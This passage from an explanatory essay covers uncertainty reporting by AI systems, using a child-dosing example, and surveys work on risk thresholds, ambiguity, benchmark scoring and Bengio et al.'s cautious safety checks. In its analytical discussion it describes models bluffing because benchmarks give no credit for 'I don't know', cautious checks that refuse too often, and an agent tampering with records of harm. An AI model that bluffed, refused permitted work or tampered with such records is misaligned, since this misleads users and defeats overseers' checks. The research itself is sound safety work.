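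Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can state probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. This is a good argument for reporting, because a system that outputs only "two tablets" has already set a threshold for the doctor. But Rudner had pointed out that stating a probability also means deciding that the evidence for that number is good enough. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that researchers make such judgements much earlier, for example when they decide how to classify borderline tumours in a study of a toxic chemical. In an AI system, the early judgements include which rivals to search for, which to leave out of the report, and how to design the learning algorithm, and a user who sees only the final probabilities can't undo them.

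*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to a contest in which researchers tried to predict how people's lives would turn out. Their models did poorly. If we wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to help people more effectively. If we make the opposite mistake, governments may spend money on algorithms that don't work and harm the people they were supposed to help. Weighing these mistakes requires a value judgement, even though how predictable the outcomes are is a factual question.

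If the user would bear the loss, it seems best to let them set the threshold. But in the dosing example the child would bear it, and neither the doctor nor the software company should be free to choose whatever threshold saves the most time. Other industries leave such choices to regulators. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Developers of the most advanced AI systems usually set limits on what a model can do before they must add safeguards, rather than state an acceptable probability of harm. Some researchers have proposed asking the public, or panels that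 represent different interests, to help choose the limits.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that whoever sets a limit must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and what to do when these quantities are uncertain. Regulators can't do this for every question someone might ask a chatbot. A reasonable compromise is for regulators to set limits where third parties could suffer serious harm, and for developers to choose a default elsewhere, publish it and let users change it.

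### Four kinds of report

The threshold rule requires three quantities, and different people know them. The system has a credence in the rival, the user usually knows the loss, and the cost of asking depends on which observation would settle the matter. Common forms of report leave out some of this information:

| Form | What the doctor reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | "Two tablets is right for this child with probability 0.8." | Whether the figure comes from evidence about children |
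| Interval | "The probability is between 0.2 and 0.8." | Why the interval is wide and what would narrow it |
| Named rivals | "Children may need the adult dose or half of it. The trials included only adults." | How to find out, and which is more probable |
| Separating observation | "Results from children would show which dose is right." | How urgent it is to find out |

A single probability may be enough for a doctor who has to decide immediately. Otherwise, if the report has room for only two sentences, it seems better to name the rival hypotheses and the observation that would distinguish them than to give a number that depends mostly on the system's prior.

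McCormick's (2026) position paper, *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, makes a similar case for science. It argues that when many mechanisms could have produced the same data, a single interval or uncertainty score can be "actively misleading", because it can lead scientists to seek more data or better estimates when they need a different kind of data or a further assumption. Language models make the problem worse by quickly turning a set of incompatible explanations into one fluent story, which McCormick calls "narrative collapse". The paper leaves open how often this happens in present systems. A list of possible causes avoids narrative collapse only if it also shows which causes exclude one another and what evidence would distinguish them.

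McCormick proves that when two mechanisms would produce exactly the same data but imply different answers to a question, any method that chooses one answer from the data alone has a worst-case error rate of at least 50 percent. Such a method must give the first mechanism's answer with the same probability, r, whichever mechanism is real. It is wrong with probability 1 − r if the first mechanism is real, and with probability at least r if the second is. Because r and 1 − r add up to 1, at least one of them must be one half or more.

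A simulation based on Gregor Mendel's peas shows how the right data can remove the ambiguity. Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other and got round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. His theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a rule that ignores the parents and makes each pea round with probability 3/4 and, independently, yellow with probability 3/4. More peas from the same cross can't distinguish the two. But if a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the other rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

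McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on the first cross alone and 60 on several crosses with labels, then tested them all on the cross with a wrinkled green plant. Among the networks that performed best on held-out data, the average disagreement was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second. This difference is less impressive than it sounds because the second group's training data included examples of the test cross. The example still illustrates why a report should request data from a different cross rather than more peas from the same one.

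McCormick recommends that any claim to have discovered a mechanism come with a short "mechanism card" listing the assumptions about the mechanism and about how the measurements relate to it, what remains undecided, and at least one result that would prove the claim wrong. McCormick accepts that preferring the simplest explanation often works, but wants researchers to say what they mean by "simplest" and which other explanations remain possible without that preference. A full card would be far too long for an ordinary chatbot answer, but one sentence is usually enough to describe a result that would prove the answer wrong.

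### Unclear questions and missing evidence

If a doctor types "What is the right dose?" without describing the patient, the system may be unsure whether the patient is an adult or a child. It may also be unsure what dose children need. The doctor can clear up the first uncertainty in a word but probably not the second, which comes from the training data. Asking the doctor about the second would waste time unless the doctor knew of another trial.

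The line between the two is less clear when the training data leave a goal ambiguous. More ordinary CoinRun levels would not show whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level, but the game's designers know which they meant to reward, so the agent could ask them, just as a chatbot could ask a user to explain an unclear request. But finding out what dose children need requires evidence about children, because no designer decided it.

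*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) shows why a single uncertainty score is a poor guide here. A language model may be uncertain about the most common type of rock in the earth's crust because mafic rock is the answer for the oceans and granite for the continents. Either answer is acceptable, so the uncertainty isn't a sign of error. The researchers tested six uncertainty scores and found that they predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Taking ambiguity into account improved the predictions, but the scores themselves were bad at detecting it. For one model, each score ranked a randomly chosen ambiguous question above a randomly chosen clear one only 54 or 55 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. A classifier that used the model's internal activity did so 73 percent of the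 time.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov et al., 2026) divides uncertainty into three parts and matches each with an action. "Specification uncertainty" is the part the user could remove by explaining what they meant, so the system should ask. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so developers should improve the model. Residual aleatoric uncertainty would remain after both steps, and the system can avoid that risk only by not answering.

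The researchers estimate the three parts by having a language model write several possible clarifications of a question and having several other models answer each version. The average entropy of these answers gives the residual part. Specification uncertainty measures how much each model's answers change between clarifications, and epistemic uncertainty measures how much the models differ after averaging each model's answers over the clarifications. The three parts add up to the entropy of the average answer across all models and clarifications.

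Suppose the patient is equally likely to be an adult or a child. Every model gives two tablets a probability of 1 for adults, and gives one and two tablets equal probability for children. Overall, two tablets has a probability of 0.75, and the entropy is 0.562. If the doctor said whether the patient was an adult or a child, the entropy would be 0 for an adult and 0.693 for a child, an average of 0.347. Specification uncertainty is the difference between the overall entropy and this average, 0.215. Epistemic uncertainty is 0 because the models all give the same probabilities.

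That zero would be a mistake if the models give one and two tablets equal probability because none of them has seen data on children. The method would treat their shared ignorance as chance and recommend not answering, although a trial could settle the question. Ensembles have this weakness with any tie their members handle alike. The method can detect an unclear request, but it correctly classifies an ambiguity left by training only if the models disagree about it.

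Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 passages with questions, before and after deleting the words needed for the answer. With an ensemble of four different models, a randomly chosen damaged passage had higher specification uncertainty than a randomly chosen intact one 79 percent of the time. The figures for the residual and epistemic parts were 54 and 52 percent. But ordinary total uncertainty, measured without clarifications, reached 78 percent. Specification uncertainty helped more on 1,971 trivia questions, of which 1,141 were ambiguous. They report 60 percent for the same four models and 66 to 67 percent for two other ensembles, while ordinary total uncertainty was no better than chance.

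The results were similar for pictures and speech. For pictures with either 10 or 30 percent hidden, specification uncertainty distinguished the two versions 66 to 69 percent of the time, while the other two parts did little better than chance. For passages read aloud with the key words missing, it reached 77 percent, compared with 74 percent for ordinary total uncertainty. Ordinary total uncertainty was better than all three parts at predicting wrong answers in every test with clear text questions, so the method is mainly useful for deciding when to ask the user for more information. It relies on clarifications generated by a language model, so it can miss any meaning they don't cover.

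A system should also avoid asking unhelpful questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues recommend choosing the question expected to reduce the entropy of the answer most. In the dosing example, "Is the patient a child?" would reduce it by 0.215 on average, while "What colour are the tablets?" would presumably not reduce it at all. Entropy doesn't measure stakes, so a system that knows the possible losses should base its choice on those instead.

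### Tests that never reward "I don't know"

Developers want their models to do well on standard tests, and many of these tests discourage reports of doubt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and found that nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model with credences of 0.51 and 0.49 in two rival hypotheses has an expected score of 0.51 if it states the first as fact and zero if it says that it can't tell.

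Kalai and colleagues suggest that each question should state a confidence target, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. Guessing then has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the model with credences of 0.51 and 0.49 would lose 3.9 points on average by guessing and should answer "I don't know".

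The dosing example follows the same rule. Compared with asking first, recommending two tablets at once gains 1 extra point if the favoured hypothesis is true and loses 99 if the rival is. A penalty of 99 corresponds to a confidence target of 0.99, which leaves a credence of 1 percent in the rival. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm from a mistake, but that this harm varies too much between users and applications for a general test. They argue that even an arbitrary target is fair if the question states it, because a good model can adjust to any target.

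The proposal would remove a clear incentive to bluff, but it wouldn't reward a good report of a tie. "I don't know" would score 0 points, and so would an explanation that the trials included only adults and that children may need half the dose. McCormick proposes a better test for this purpose. Its designers would supply some data, a question, all the answers compatible with the data, and at least one observation that would rule some of them out. They would mark a model on whether it found the compatible answers, kept incompatible ones apart and suggested a useful observation. Neither test would give a model a rival hypothesis it doesn't already represent, but McCormick's would at least reveal the omission.

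### Acting on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

So far, the system has weighed each hypothesis by its credence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose judging an action by the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the most pessimistic member thinks an action is safe enough, so does the member who is right.

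Real theories aren't all equally plausible, so the researchers need a way to decide which ones count. Their first method multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, then takes the probability of harm from the theory with the highest product as an upper limit. They prove that, with enough independent observations from one source, the true probability of harm is no higher than this limit. But the proof requires any two theories to make different predictions about the observations, so it doesn't cover theories that the data cannot distinguish. Suppose the favoured theory has a posterior of 0.98 and predicts a 3 percent chance of harm to the child, while its rival has a posterior of 0.02 and predicts certain harm. The products are 0.0294 and 0.02, so the method reports a limit of 3 percent, and more data on adults would never correct it because both theories predict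 the same results for adults.

Their second method does work for ties. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. In the dosing example, an engineer who wanted to be 95 percent sure of keeping a true rival with a prior of 0.02 would have to set α below 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The rival would then remain on the list, and the system would treat two tablets as certain to harm the child.

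This protects the child but ignores how improbable the rival is. A rival with a credence of 0.5 percent would still be on the list, so the system would refuse to recommend two tablets and earn 0 points. Recommending them at once would earn an average of 9.45 points, and asking first would earn 8.95. The cautious method therefore seems more useful for deciding when to ask than when to refuse, since an unnecessary question loses far fewer points than an unnecessary refusal.

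Bengio and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that the method can be too cautious. In their game, an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the safety check rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the check rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a simpler check based on the average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, along with calculating posteriors and finding the most cautious theory quickly.

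Any system trained on records of harm could face a tie between two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, the theories fit equally well and the ratio of their credences stays the same. Their predictions differ only if the recording fails or the agent tampers with it. If α is small enough and the true theory has a prior above 0, both theories will very probably stay on the list, so the system can avoid tampering before it has ever seen any.

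Bengio and other researchers have since developed the idea at LawZero, an AI safety organisation. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a planned system that would estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. A separate safety check would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the predicted log-odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. They are sensitive to small risks, so an increase from 0.1 to 2 percent raises them by 3.0, slightly more than an increase from 20 to 80 percent.

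People would define harm in words, and the system would keep several readings of an unclear definition open instead of settling on one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also want the system to avoid more confidence than the posterior supports. For example, it should not give a statement a probability above 95 percent if the posterior probability is below 90 percent. They prove that such cases become rare with enough computing power, assuming that training converges on the posterior. But they acknowledge that their argument doesn't show whether the posterior itself reflects the relevant dangers. If the data and the prior strongly favour "children need the same dose", an honest report of the posterior will also favour that hypothesis.

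The design also requires the system's probabilities to be consistent. The probability it gives an event directly should equal the average of the event's probabilities under the possible explanations, weighted by its credence in each. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current language models that had no special training for this. Each question gave a model some records, such as a fault inspection log, and separate prompts asked for the probability of an event, of each possible explanation, and of the event given each explanation. The direct answers differed from those calculated from the explanations by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions.

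In every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, so developers could use inconsistencies as a warning sign without knowing the right answers. But a tie between hypotheses would not trigger this warning, because a model that gives "same dose" a credence of 0.98 can be perfectly consistent and still have no evidence about children. Potash's questions also supplied the possible explanations, so a model could do well without being able to generate any itself.
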